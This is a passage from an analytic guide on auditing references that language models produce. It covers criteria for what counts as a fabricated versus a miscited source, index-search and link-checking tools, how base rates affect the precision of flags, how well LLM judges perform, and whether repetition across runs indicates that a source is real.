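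That check works when the auditor knows which paper the model should have cited. In an ordinary answer, the auditor doesn't know this, and GPT-5's reference would look correct because it describes a real paper. The auditor would have to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

### Where an error becomes a fabrication

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) classifies a reference to a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, with a metadata error. It classifies a real title paired with a different real work's authors as fabricated, because no work has that title and those authors.

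A reference with a wrong detail is an error rather than a fabrication if its other details identify one real work. For example, "Sorokin" for "Socher" is an error if the title, year and venue are right. A DOI that doesn't resolve is also an error if the other details identify the paper. But a DOI that leads to a different paper makes the reference a fabrication, because the reference then points to two works.

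Court cases get stricter treatment. A reporter citation gives the volume and page where a court's opinion appears. A real case name with the wrong reporter citation counts as fabricated, presumably because many cases have similar names and the volume and page tell them apart. Naboulsi suspects that the study missed some of these fabrications. The judge model could not search the main database of case law, and it classified almost half of the legal references after a single search, marking 90 percent of those as real. One search can easily confirm the name without confirming the volume and page.

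A match in an index is not enough to apply this rule. Naboulsi at first accepted every reference that matched an index, then checked 20 of them by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. A judge model re-examined 6,852 such references and classified 26.8 percent as fabricated. A hand check of its "fabricated" verdicts upheld only 80 percent, but the original matching had clearly let many fabricated references through.

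*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a much stricter test. It compares the title, authors, identifier, venue and year with the true record, and labels the reference "fake" if any one of them is inconsistent. It allows for different ways of writing a name and for the different years and venues of a preprint and its published version.

The table shows how each set of rules would classify six references to a real paper. Each reference is correct except for the fault described.

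| Fault | Naser's score | Topaz and colleagues | Naboulsi | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 80, confirmed | real, with an error | real | fake, unless another version has that year |
| Right first author, five invented coauthors | 83, confirmed | real, with an error | real | fake |
| Authors of a different paper | 80, confirmed | real, with an error | fabricated | fake |
| Working DOI of a different paper | 100, confirmed | real title, no valid identifier | fabricated | fake |
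| Dead DOI | 100, confirmed | real title, no valid identifier | real | fake |
| Last 4 of 10 title words missing | 76, not confirmed | fabricated | real, most likely | fake |

Naboulsi's criterion is the most useful of these for checking answers because it is based on what happens when a reader tries to find the source. Listing a second paper's authors might send the reader to that paper, while invented coauthors would not. The criterion works less well when the citation has a working DOI for a different paper. If the title, authors, journal and year all match one paper, the reader can still find it in seconds. It seems better to count the wrong DOI as a metadata error and flag it separately, since a reader who only follows the link will end up at the wrong paper.

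### The 26-model study as a test case

The results of Topaz and colleagues depend heavily on where the line is drawn. They asked each model to include an identifier in its reference, and they searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was a fabricated one from a published paper, so there was no original work to recover and a model could succeed only by naming some other real paper.

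They sorted the responses into four groups. In 30.9 percent, which they call "verifiable", the title was real and an identifier led to the same paper. In 12.0 percent, the title was real but no identifier led to it. In 55.4 percent, the title matched nothing, and the other 1.7 percent were declined answers. If only PubMed numbers count as identifiers, the verifiable share falls to 18.0 percent, but the share of fabricated references stays the same because it depends only on whether the title matches.

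Only 51.7 percent of the verifiable references had the right authors. Shortened author lists cannot explain this, because the matching rule allows them. The usual cause was invented coauthors, which are errors rather than fabrications under Naboulsi's distinction.

Rao and Callison-Burch's rule for matching authors would have missed most of these mistakes because it compares only the first author's surname. By that rule, their models got the authors right in 90.7 percent of references. When they required every surname to match, the figure fell to 79.6 percent. But of the references that passed the first test and failed the second, a third only left out some coauthors, and another 27 percent differed only in how they wrote a name. Both accuracy rates are well above 51.7 percent, probably in large part because these models could search the web.

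Checking only whether a cited work exists can miss large differences in how accurately models name its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6 and 76.6 percent of their responses, respectively, but Opus named the right authors in 78.7 percent of those references and Sonnet in 28.7 percent.

Across all 26 models, 14.9 percent of responses were correct in every field. Shi and colleagues count a reference as fake if it contains any error, and by that definition 83.4 percent of responses contained a fake reference. The figure falls to 55.4 percent if only references with untraceable titles count as fake. The 28 percent of responses that count as fake only under the broader definition gave the title of a real paper but got something else wrong.

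### Whether such errors are harmless

Shi and colleagues argue that listing the wrong authors does real damage because it credits people who did not do the work or do not exist. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that citation databases use identifiers to link papers, so one bad DOI can add a false link to the record.

Ansari makes a different argument, that familiar names and working links make reviewers less suspicious. Of the 100 flagged references, 27 went into a category for mixtures of real and invented details, which combines two different problems. One reference in it has the author names from a real 2020 paper but the wrong title, volume and page numbers, so a search for the title finds nothing. Another, the MuSR reference, leads straight to the paper. Ansari describes all 100 in the introduction as citations to sources that do not exist, but the MuSR paper does exist.

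The case for leniency is that a reader who can find the paper can check the claim, even if the reference names the wrong authors. Topaz and colleagues note that errors like these were common in journals before language models. They are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against a database record, 57.9 percent of the references with one or two wrong fields became fully correct, compared with only 2 of the 14 that clearly described a different paper.

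Lenient matching is better for checking whether an answer is sound, with metadata errors counted separately. Calling these errors fabrications would make a model that misnames coauthors look as bad as one that invents papers, and could expose human authors to the penalties some editors want for fake references. Someone preparing a reference list for publication has good reason to be stricter, because the names and numbers have to be right.

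A wrong author list suggests that the model wrote the reference from memory, which is a reason to check more carefully whether the paper supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues did not test support, so their data can't show how reliable this warning sign is. It is probably weaker for models with web search. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these models often locate the right paper but get its details wrong, apparently because they fill them in from memory instead of copying them from the page.

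## Checking whether a cited source exists

Once an auditor has decided what counts as a match, they search for one. This is the easiest check to automate, and several teams released tools for it in 2026. The tools are less dependable than their best results suggest. One tool's flags were correct 98 percent of the time in one collection and 29 percent of the time in another.

### One reference, step by step

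Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, built that tool, CiteVerifier, and ran it on two collections. The first held about 332,000 references that 13 language models had produced on request, in 40 fields of computer science. The second held 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published at eight leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Each reference goes through up to six steps:

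1. GROBID, a program that extracts references from PDFs, splits the reference into title, authors, year and venue.
2. CiteVerifier looks for the title among references it has already checked, which saves repeat searches for popular papers.
3. It searches DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and then Google Scholar.
4. If neither has the title, it searches the open web, where it may find technical reports and papers too new for the indexes.
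5. If that fails, a language model reads the original reference again, in case GROBID split it wrongly, and the search starts over with the corrected title.
6. A person looks for whatever is still missing.

The steps that need the fewest resources come first, so only a few references reach the more demanding ones. CiteVerifier compares only titles, with a cut-off of 0.9. A reference with a real title but invented authors therefore passes, so the auditor still has to compare the other details.

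The last step takes by far the most work. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 of the published references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them, each at least twice. One flagged reference was "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane. Google Scholar and DBLP had nothing under that title. A longer search found a paper by the same authors at the same conference, titled "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" plus a long subtitle, so the reference had a metadata error.

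Another reference named a paper called "Heimdallr" at OSDI 2021, an operating systems conference. The researchers checked the complete proceedings and found no such paper. That is much stronger evidence than an empty search, because a conference's own list of its papers should have no gaps. The same approach works for a journal article if the reference gives a volume and page numbers.

### Why "not found" does not mean "does not exist"

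Most of the 2,530 flagged references were harmless. The assistants found 1,301 by searching longer, and another 490 pointed to websites, blogs, code repositories and other things that scholarly indexes don't list. That left 739 bad references, of which 136 were real works with wrong details and 603 were untraceable.

Zhao and colleagues ran into the same problem in their audit of 111 million references. Their first search, in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, failed to match 4.9 percent, or more than five million references. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33 percent, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54 percent. So more than two thirds of the original misses came from sources the index was not meant to include or from badly extracted titles.

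The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. To estimate how many were fabricated, they counted only the rise since before chatbots in references they still couldn't find, rather than all of them. This is a sensible way to estimate the total, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular reference is fabricated.

Scholarly indexes don't cover US case law, so searching them will miss nearly every real court opinion. Naboulsi asked models about little-cited federal cases, among other things, and would have counted correct answers as fabrications by relying on those indexes. Naboulsi instead looked up legal citations in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and labelled those without a match "unverifiable".

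Failing to find a cited work in an index is informative only if the index would probably have listed it. A missing DBLP entry is strong evidence that a recent paper at a large AI conference doesn't exist, but it is no evidence against a regional newspaper article or a government report from the 1980s. Searching more indexes helps only somewhat, because works missing from one index are often obscure ones that the others also lack.

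Finding a title can also mislead. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a 2018 article on detecting hardware Trojans with thermal maps. Google Scholar listed it only because other papers had cited it. There was no PDF, and the volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect it may be an internal paper that outsiders can't get, but they counted it as untraceable. Zhao and colleagues would probably have accepted it, since they treat a work as real if several papers cite the same title. That rule accepts obscure works that are real, but also any invented reference that enough people have copied.

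### The case for a third label

A checker with only two labels has to call the Trojan article either real or fabricated, and the evidence supports neither. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) used three labels for 17,443 references that four models had written from memory. A program scored each reference against the closest record in Crossref or Semantic Scholar, much as Naser did, and labeled it "existing" if it scored at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it fell in between.

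They then checked 100 references by hand. Of the 32 that the program had labeled as existing, 31 existed, and of the 33 it had labeled as fabricated, 29 were fabricated. Of the 35 it had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the human checker could not classify the other 15 either. The unresolved references therefore could not all be treated as fabricated or all as real. The program's labels matched the human checker's for 75 percent of the references.

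The third label, "unresolved", also changes how to report a fabrication rate. When Claude Sonnet answered with no special restrictions, 15.7 percent of its references were fabricated and 46.2 percent were unresolved, so the true fabrication rate could have been anywhere from about 16 to 62 percent. If the unresolved references were like those in the hand-checked sample, at least 37 percent were fabricated. Reporting only the 15.7 percent would make the model look much better than it was.

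Their middle label depends only on the score, so it covers both invented titles that resemble real ones and real papers with incomplete records. The label is more useful if it reflects what the search could rule out. "Fabricated" would then require positive evidence, such as a complete table of contents without the article, or a miss in several indexes that should all have listed it. After a single miss, the auditor would label the source "unverifiable" and note why.

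The reason a source is unverifiable matters because a later check may settle whether it exists. Naboulsi had a judge model with web search check references, then repeated the check on 500 of them. Of the 79 it first labelled unverifiable, it labelled 43 fabricated, 16 real and 20 unverifiable the second time. In another part of the study, 45 of 188 unverifiable verdicts included a note that a website had refused access. A person with a library subscription could presumably have settled many of those quickly.

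### Dead links and invented ones

A web address is easier to test than a reference because one can try to open it. If it fails, an archived copy shows that the page once existed. Rao and colleagues call a failed link stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page, and hallucinated if it has no copy from any date.

The first step is to decide whether a link is really dead, which takes care because some errors occur even when the page exists. Error 404 means that the server has no such page, while error 403 means that access is blocked, and publishers of academic journals often send it to automated visitors. For one of the models in the study, 17 percent of cited addresses gave error 403. Rao and colleagues opened 383 such addresses in a real browser and found only one dead page, so they were right to leave this error out of their count of dead links.

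The table gives their results for ten systems that answered the same 100 research questions.

| System | Addresses | Did not open | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
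| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Gemini's deep research system cited 113 addresses per report, so a typical report had about 15 that probably never existed, compared with between one and two for OpenAI's. OpenAI's system had more dead links than most of the others, but two thirds of them were stale, which suggests it found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the roughly 110 dead links from the four smaller OpenAI systems were in the archive, so those systems were probably composing some addresses from memory.

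Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the rates are best read as estimates that could be somewhat too high or too low. They could be too high because the Wayback Machine never saved many real pages, and the method counts these as invented once they go offline. The study also counted failed connections as dead links, although about half of those the team later retried in a browser led to working sites. Other errors could make the rates too low. For example, a site may send every unknown address to its home page, so that an invented link appears to work.

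The share of addresses that do not open also varies by subject. In a larger test with three newer models and 168,021 addresses, it ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine.

Invented links are at least easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program, urlhealth, that reports whether a link is live, dead or probably invented, so the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10 to 20 percent of links remained "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the program. In a sample of unknown links from the larger test, 89 percent led to working sites.

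This test measured only whether the links opened. A model can pass by replacing an invented address with any live page on the same subject, which would turn a fabricated source into a swapped one.

### Why one tool can be right 98 or 29 percent of the time

Xu and colleagues checked CiteVerifier's flags by hand in both collections. In the references written by language models, 392 of 400 sampled flags were correct, compared with 739 of 2,530 in the published papers. CiteVerifier still made far fewer false alarms in the published papers, so the lower share of correct flags doesn't mean it works worse on them.

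The reliability of a flag depends on three numbers. Let b be the share of references that are bad, d the share of bad references that the tool flags, and f the share of sound references that it flags by mistake. Then bd of all references are correct flags, (1 − b)f are false alarms, and the share of flags that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

We can estimate all three from the published counts. In the first collection, the tool flagged 166,876 references. If 98 percent of those flags were right, about 163,500 references were bad and 3,300 were false alarms. Xu and colleagues also checked 400 unflagged references in each collection and found no bad ones, so we can assume for now that the tool catches every bad reference (d = 1).

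| | Model output | Published papers |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 331,809 | 2,199,409 |
| References flagged | 166,876 | 2,530 |
| Bad references (b) | 49.3% | 0.034% |
| Sound references flagged (f) | 2.0% | 0.08% |
| Flags that were right | 98% | 29% |

The model output had about one sound reference for every bad one. The tool flagged one sound reference in 50, so it raised about one false alarm for every 50 correct flags. The published papers had 2,975 sound references for every bad one. The tool flagged only one sound reference in about 1,230, but there were so many that it still raised 2.4 false alarms for every correct flag, which means 29 percent of its flags were correct.

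If the tool had flagged 2 percent of sound references in the published papers too, it would have raised about 43,600 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of its flags would have been right. It did better partly because the team removed extraction errors before counting the flags.

The assumption that d is 1 is supported for the model output but not for the published papers. When a sample of 400 contains no bad references, the true share could still be as high as about 0.75 percent (three divided by the sample size, a standard rule of thumb). In the model output, that would mean at most about 1,200 missed bad references, compared with 163,500 caught. In the published papers, it could mean 16,500 missed and only 739 caught, so the sample is far too small to show that the tool found most of the bad references there.

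Audits of language model answers usually fall between these two cases. For a model without web search, half of the references may be bad, and a flag from a tool like this is nearly always right. If a model with web search invents 3 percent of its references, then with the same 2 percent false alarm rate, about 61 percent of the flags would be right. The auditor can estimate b by checking a random sample by hand, and should do so before quoting someone else's figure for a tool's precision.

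### Asking a language model whether a reference is real

Asking a language model whether a reference is valid is a poor substitute for searching the indexes. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references from their study of published papers, 50 sound and 50 bad, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38 percent of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 27 of the 100. The best model, ERNIE 4.5, reached 56 percent by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 sound references.

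These scores are too low to be a fair measure of the models. A checker that guesses will get about 50 percent of a balanced set right, whichever answer it gives more often. A score of 27 percent means that something misled it. The most likely cause is the choice of references. The bad ones had all got past reviewers at leading conferences, so they presumably looked plausible. If the sound ones included works that the assistants had found only after a long search, those works would have looked more suspicious than the bad references. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they turned on web search through an outside service, which may not have given the models their full search tools.

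Newer models do much better on a larger test. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references, mostly to AI papers, and introduced 14 kinds of error into more than half of them. Claude Opus 4.7, answering from memory, caught 90.6 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the sound ones. Other models were much worse at telling the two apart. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, caught about as many bad references but also flagged 70.2 percent of the sound ones.

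A model working from memory has trouble with recent papers because its training data can't include anything published after its training ended. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of the sound references in the main test, which date mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76 percent of sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.7 did not get worse on the newer papers, but they may have been in its training data.

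Letting the model search does not automatically help. With access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, GPT-5.1 caught 97 percent of the bad references instead of 84, but its false alarm rate rose from 41 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate more than tripled, to 43 percent, when it could call a lookup tool. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one index failed to return it, wrongly treating "not found" as "does not exist".

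Changing the order of the steps solved most of this problem. The program bibtex-updater first checked each reference by fixed rules and labelled it verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones went to Sonnet 4.6, which could search up to five times. This combination caught 99 percent of the bad references and flagged 3.7 percent of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues wrote the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as a best case.

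The last two columns apply the formula above to these rates. They give the share of flags that would be right if half of the references were bad, and if 2 percent were.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged | Flags right, 50% bad | Flags right, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 90% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 85% | 11% |
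| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 67% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with index searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 67% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 56% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 96% | 35% |

At 2 percent, two in three flags from even the best combination would be wrong. Many of the errors in this test are wrong details in references to real works, such as the wrong conference, so the figures don't measure fabrication alone.

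### How checkers do on messier references

The references in that test are neat database entries about AI papers. Real answers cite a wider range of sources, and an index lookup alone handles them badly. When Naboulsi compared the lookup's verdicts with hand labels for 50 citations, 46 percent matched. Adding the judge model with web search raised this to 96 percent, but 88 percent of the citations were real, so calling every citation real would have scored 88 percent. On a harder sample of 150, the full system agreed with the hand labels 72 percent of the time, against 55 percent for calling everything real. The second result is more convincing because the system beat that baseline by a wider margin. All the hand labels came from one person.

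CiteAudit extracts the details from a reference, looks them up among references it has already verified, then searches the web, and checks scholarly sources such as Google Scholar if the web results are inconclusive. A judge model compares the details at each stage. Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit, their own system, on two sets of references. The first included 2,500 fakes the team had made by altering real references, and the second included 467 bad references from real manuscripts. They report that CiteAudit caught 97 percent of the fakes in the first set and 95 percent of the bad references in the second, and wrongly flagged 3.8 and 5.2 percent of the sound references.

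Even so, the share of its flags that were right fell from 95 to 75 percent, again mostly because of the base rate. Fakes made up 41 percent of the first set and 14 percent of the second. That difference alone would have lowered the share to about 81 percent if the error rates had stayed the same.

The commercial systems' results changed between the two sets in ways that the base rate can't explain. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the first set but 1,379 of 2,889 (48 percent) in the second. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17 to 47 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 94 to 26 percent. Shi and colleagues say that the models behaved consistently across the two sets, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also noticed that models told to search the web did not always do so, and that the basis for a verdict was often unclear.

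Free tools have similar trouble with real documents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Hallucinator caught 29 and wrongly flagged 28. HalRef flagged 73 percent of the bad references and 75 percent of the sound ones, so its flags did not help separate the two. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in the layout of one group of conferences. Many of the tools' mistakes came from errors in reading the PDFs, which an auditor can avoid by copying references directly from a model's answer.

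HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but caught only 18 of the bad references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed it to run offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop. It searches local copies of three indexes, which cover computer science far better than medicine or law.

A test without sound references can't show how often a checker flags them by mistake. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker on the site AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers, but a program that flags every reference would have caught all 100. The paper acknowledges this gap and calls for a test on a mix of sound and fabricated references.

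Error rates can also change while an audit is under way. Kim and colleagues ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.2 to 15.4 percent. Naboulsi's judge model labeled 37 percent of citations as fabricated in the first half of its run and about 49 percent in the second, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Anyone who relies on a hosted model for this check should keep a set of known sound and bad references and rerun the check on them with every audit.

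## What repetition across runs and models says about a source

Index searches can't verify some sources, and some subjects have no good index. An auditor can get another kind of evidence by asking the same question again, or asking a second model, and checking whether the same reference comes back.

When a model cites from memory, it tends to reproduce a well-known paper whenever the subject comes up, because the paper appears in many of the documents the model learned from, always with the same title and authors. An invented reference has no such repeated text behind it, so a small random difference early in the title leads to a different title. Real works should therefore recur in the model's answers, while most invented ones should appear only once.

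### Questioning a model about its own references

The idea dates from 2023, when Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues published *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had six models, including GPT-4, each list 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They then asked each model, in three separate conversations, who wrote each of its titles, and had it estimate how far the lists of names agreed. They borrowed the approach from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare the accounts. A model that had learned about a real paper should name the same authors each time, but if it had made up the title, it would have to make up the authors too and would probably name different ones each time.

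With GPT-4, a real title scored higher than an invented one about 88 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed worked about as well. Neither method worked on the three weakest models.

The method failed mainly on invented titles that resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times it was asked who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also failed on some real titles because the model couldn't name their writers. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable" and noted that searching publication indexes would detect inventions more accurately. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer studies use the same idea, checking whether a model gives the same reference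 again.

### How often real and invented references recur

Naser, whose ten models answered each prompt three times, found large differences between references that recurred and those that did not.

| Where the reference appeared | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| One run of three | 28.6% |
| Two or three runs | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

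Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in the references they collected from 13 models. They calculated what share of a model's citations were repeats:

stability = 1 − distinct titles / total citations

If 100 citations name 42 different papers, the stability is 0.58. DeepSeek had this stability for valid citations, the highest of any model, which means each valid title appeared 2.4 times on average. DeepSeek also had the highest stability for invalid citations, 0.23, or about 1.3 appearances per title. GPT-5 had a stability of 0.51 for valid citations and 0.04 for invalid ones. Valid citations were more stable than invalid ones for all 13 models.

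Part of DeepSeek's gap may arise because its valid citations outnumbered the invalid ones six to one and so had more chances to repeat. But group size can't explain Grok 4's results. Its invalid citations outnumbered the valid ones four to one, yet only 4 percent of the invalid ones were repeats, compared with 38 percent of the valid ones.

A bigger problem is that the prompts named a paper in each field and asked for references related to it. The most repeated valid titles include those of famous papers, such as the ones that introduced NeRF and U-Net, but also "A continuum multi-species biofilm model with a novel interaction scheme", which the models gave 103 times, probably because the prompt named it.

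Naser's figures may have a similar problem, because in part of the study the models chose five papers from a supplied list. Judging by the number of responses, each model received about 600 such prompts, which would account for roughly 30,000 of the 69,557 references. Naser doesn't say whether the repetition figures exclude these references. If the figures include them, some of the agreement comes from models choosing from the same lists of presumably real papers, and for references produced from memory, repetition is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

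### What it costs to discard one-off citations

Naser proposes a simple filter of asking three times and keeping only the citations that recur. By Naser's figures, an auditor who discards 100 citations that each appeared in only one of three runs would remove 71 bad references and lose 29 real works.

The loss of real works is probably larger. These figures use the cut-off of 80, and by the earlier estimate, around 60 percent of the references that failed it were real. If that holds for one-off citations, about 43 of the 71 "bad" references are real, and the filter discards roughly 70 real works to remove 30 bad references. One-off citations may well include a higher share of outright inventions than other citations, in which case the loss is between 29 and 70.

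The filter also lets some bad references through. Of 100 citations that recur, 11 have no match in the indexes, although some of those will be real works that narrowly missed the cut-off.

Searching for the 100 one-off citations would lose far fewer real works than discarding them all. The tool that Xu and colleagues built wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the sound references in model output. At that rate it would flag one or two of the 70 real works, and a person could then look for those by hand. The references they tested were all in computer science, which the indexes cover well, so the tool would do worse in some other fields. But it would have to do far worse before discarding everything became the better choice.

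Repetition is more useful for deciding what to check first. An auditor who already has several runs can start with the citations that appear in only one run, since those are more likely to be bad. Extra runs are rarely worth paying for just to get this ordering, because three runs cost three times as much as one and the auditor still has to do the searches.

### Which real works fail the test

Whether a real work recurs depends on how readily the model cites it. Let p be the chance that the model cites the work in any one run. If the work appears at all in three independent runs, the chance that it appears at least twice is

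(3p²(1 − p) + p³) / (1 − (1 − p)³)

| Chance of a citation in one run (p) | Recurs | Appears only once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 3% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 2% | 98% |

The filter would keep nearly every work in the top row and discard nearly every work in the bottom two, although all of them are real.

The third row fits the earlier example of a model that picks five sources at random from 50 good ones. Three runs would cite about 14 different sources, and the filter would discard 12 of them because it treats benign variation as evidence of fabrication.

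The works that pass the filter are likely to be famous. Naser found that even without a filter, the real papers that models cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. Recent papers are likely to be filtered out because few documents in the training data mention them. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the share of invalid references rose from 28 percent for those dated 2000 to 99 percent for those dated 2025. A model that recalls so few recent papers probably won't recall the same ones every time.

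Repetition is of limited use for checking unverifiable sources, which are often obscure. If 3 percent of the invented references that appear in a set of three runs appear more than once, then recurrence raises the odds that an obscure work with a 10 percent chance of being cited in each run is real by a factor of about 3.4. A single appearance lowers those odds by less than 10 percent. For a famous work with a 90 percent chance of being cited in each run, a single appearance cuts the odds by a factor of about 36. The test is therefore most informative about famous works, which are also the easiest to look up.

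### When wrong references recur

A reference can be common in a model's training data and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title, "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", in 16 conference papers. The correct title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the wrong version. Xu and colleagues point to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, as a possible source of the error because its cite button returns the wrong title.

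Researchers then spread such errors by copying references. In a survey by the same team, 41.5 percent of 94 researchers admitted to pasting reference entries without checking them. Different models that learned from these papers could give the wrong AugMix title in every run. This does little damage because the authors, venue and year still lead to the real paper, and an auditor would record a metadata error.

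Copying can also spread references to papers that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper supposedly presented at ACL 2024, a conference on language processing. The conference had no such paper by the listed authors, and a search found nothing with a similar title.

Models can also produce the same invention without copying, because they have similar tendencies. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, the preprint *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found the invented experts Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in hundreds of independently produced documents, in roles from volcano expert to academic co-author. Stock names like these are a problem for Agrawal and colleagues' method, since a model could name the same imaginary authors every time. They matter less when the auditor compares titles, which can vary more.

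Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence when the models are closely related. Naser measured the overlap in titles between each pair of models and found that it was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.31 for the two Llama 4 models and 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The last figure may be due in large part to the supplied lists, which could account for most of those two models' references. Even so, an auditor who wants a second opinion should choose a model from a different developer, though this helps only partly because developers train on much of the same public text.

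Recurrence is also weak evidence that a source exists when the sampling temperature is low, because a model then tends to repeat an invented reference as consistently as a real one. Agrawal and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their repeated questions. An auditor who can't set the temperature should at least check that the wording of the answers varies between runs.

Repeats within a single conversation are weaker evidence still, because the model can see its earlier answers and copy a reference it invented. But references can also change a great deal as a conversation goes on. Seetha Ram (2025) found this with four Llama models in *Citation Drift*. Each model received 12 paragraphs based on well-known papers, about three papers per paragraph. Over five turns, it had to summarise the paragraph and list its references, explain how they supported the claims, rewrite the text for a graduate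 student and then for a 12-year-old, and add three related papers.

Llama 4 Maverick's references were the most stable, with an average overlap of 0.48 between consecutive turns, but 38 percent of its citations were fabricated or incorrect. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate of bad citations, 29 percent, but an overlap of only 0.06. The other two models had zero overlap and bad-citation rates of 76 and 86 percent.

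These results need caution because the study covers only 48 conversations and its figures are inconsistent. By the study's own definitions, the rate of change should equal one minus the overlap, or 0.52 for Maverick, but the reported rate is 0.20. The last turn also lowers the overlap by design, since a model that keeps three references and adds three new ones scores 0.5. An overlap of exactly zero is surprising for papers this famous, and may partly reflect changes in how the models wrote the references. The practical lesson for auditors is to start a new conversation for every run, and to check the references in the final answer even if those in the first answer were sound.

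### Why the signal fades when a system searches the web

A model that searches the web takes most of its sources from the search results, so their existence doesn't depend on the model's recall. The sources still change from run to run. In the deep research reports that Pykälä and Kaski compared, each page in the estimated pool of 4,000 has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in a given report. At that rate, shown in the bottom row of the table above, 98 percent of the pages cited in three reports would appear in only one of them.

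Suppose that 3 percent of the pages a system cites are invented and that the invented pages never recur. Then 97 percent of all the cited pages exist, compared with 96.9 percent of those that appear only once. An auditor who discarded every page that appears only once would lose nearly all of the system's sources.

When a page recurs in such a system, the most likely reason is that the search engine ranks it highly for the queries the model tends to write. A high rank suggests that the page exists and is on the right subject, but it is weak evidence that the page supports the claim, and the same unsuitable page can come back in every run.

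## Finding real sources attached to the wrong claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example of a swapped source. A model stated that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91 percent and cited a PubMed number. The number is real, but it belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the right trial in its text.

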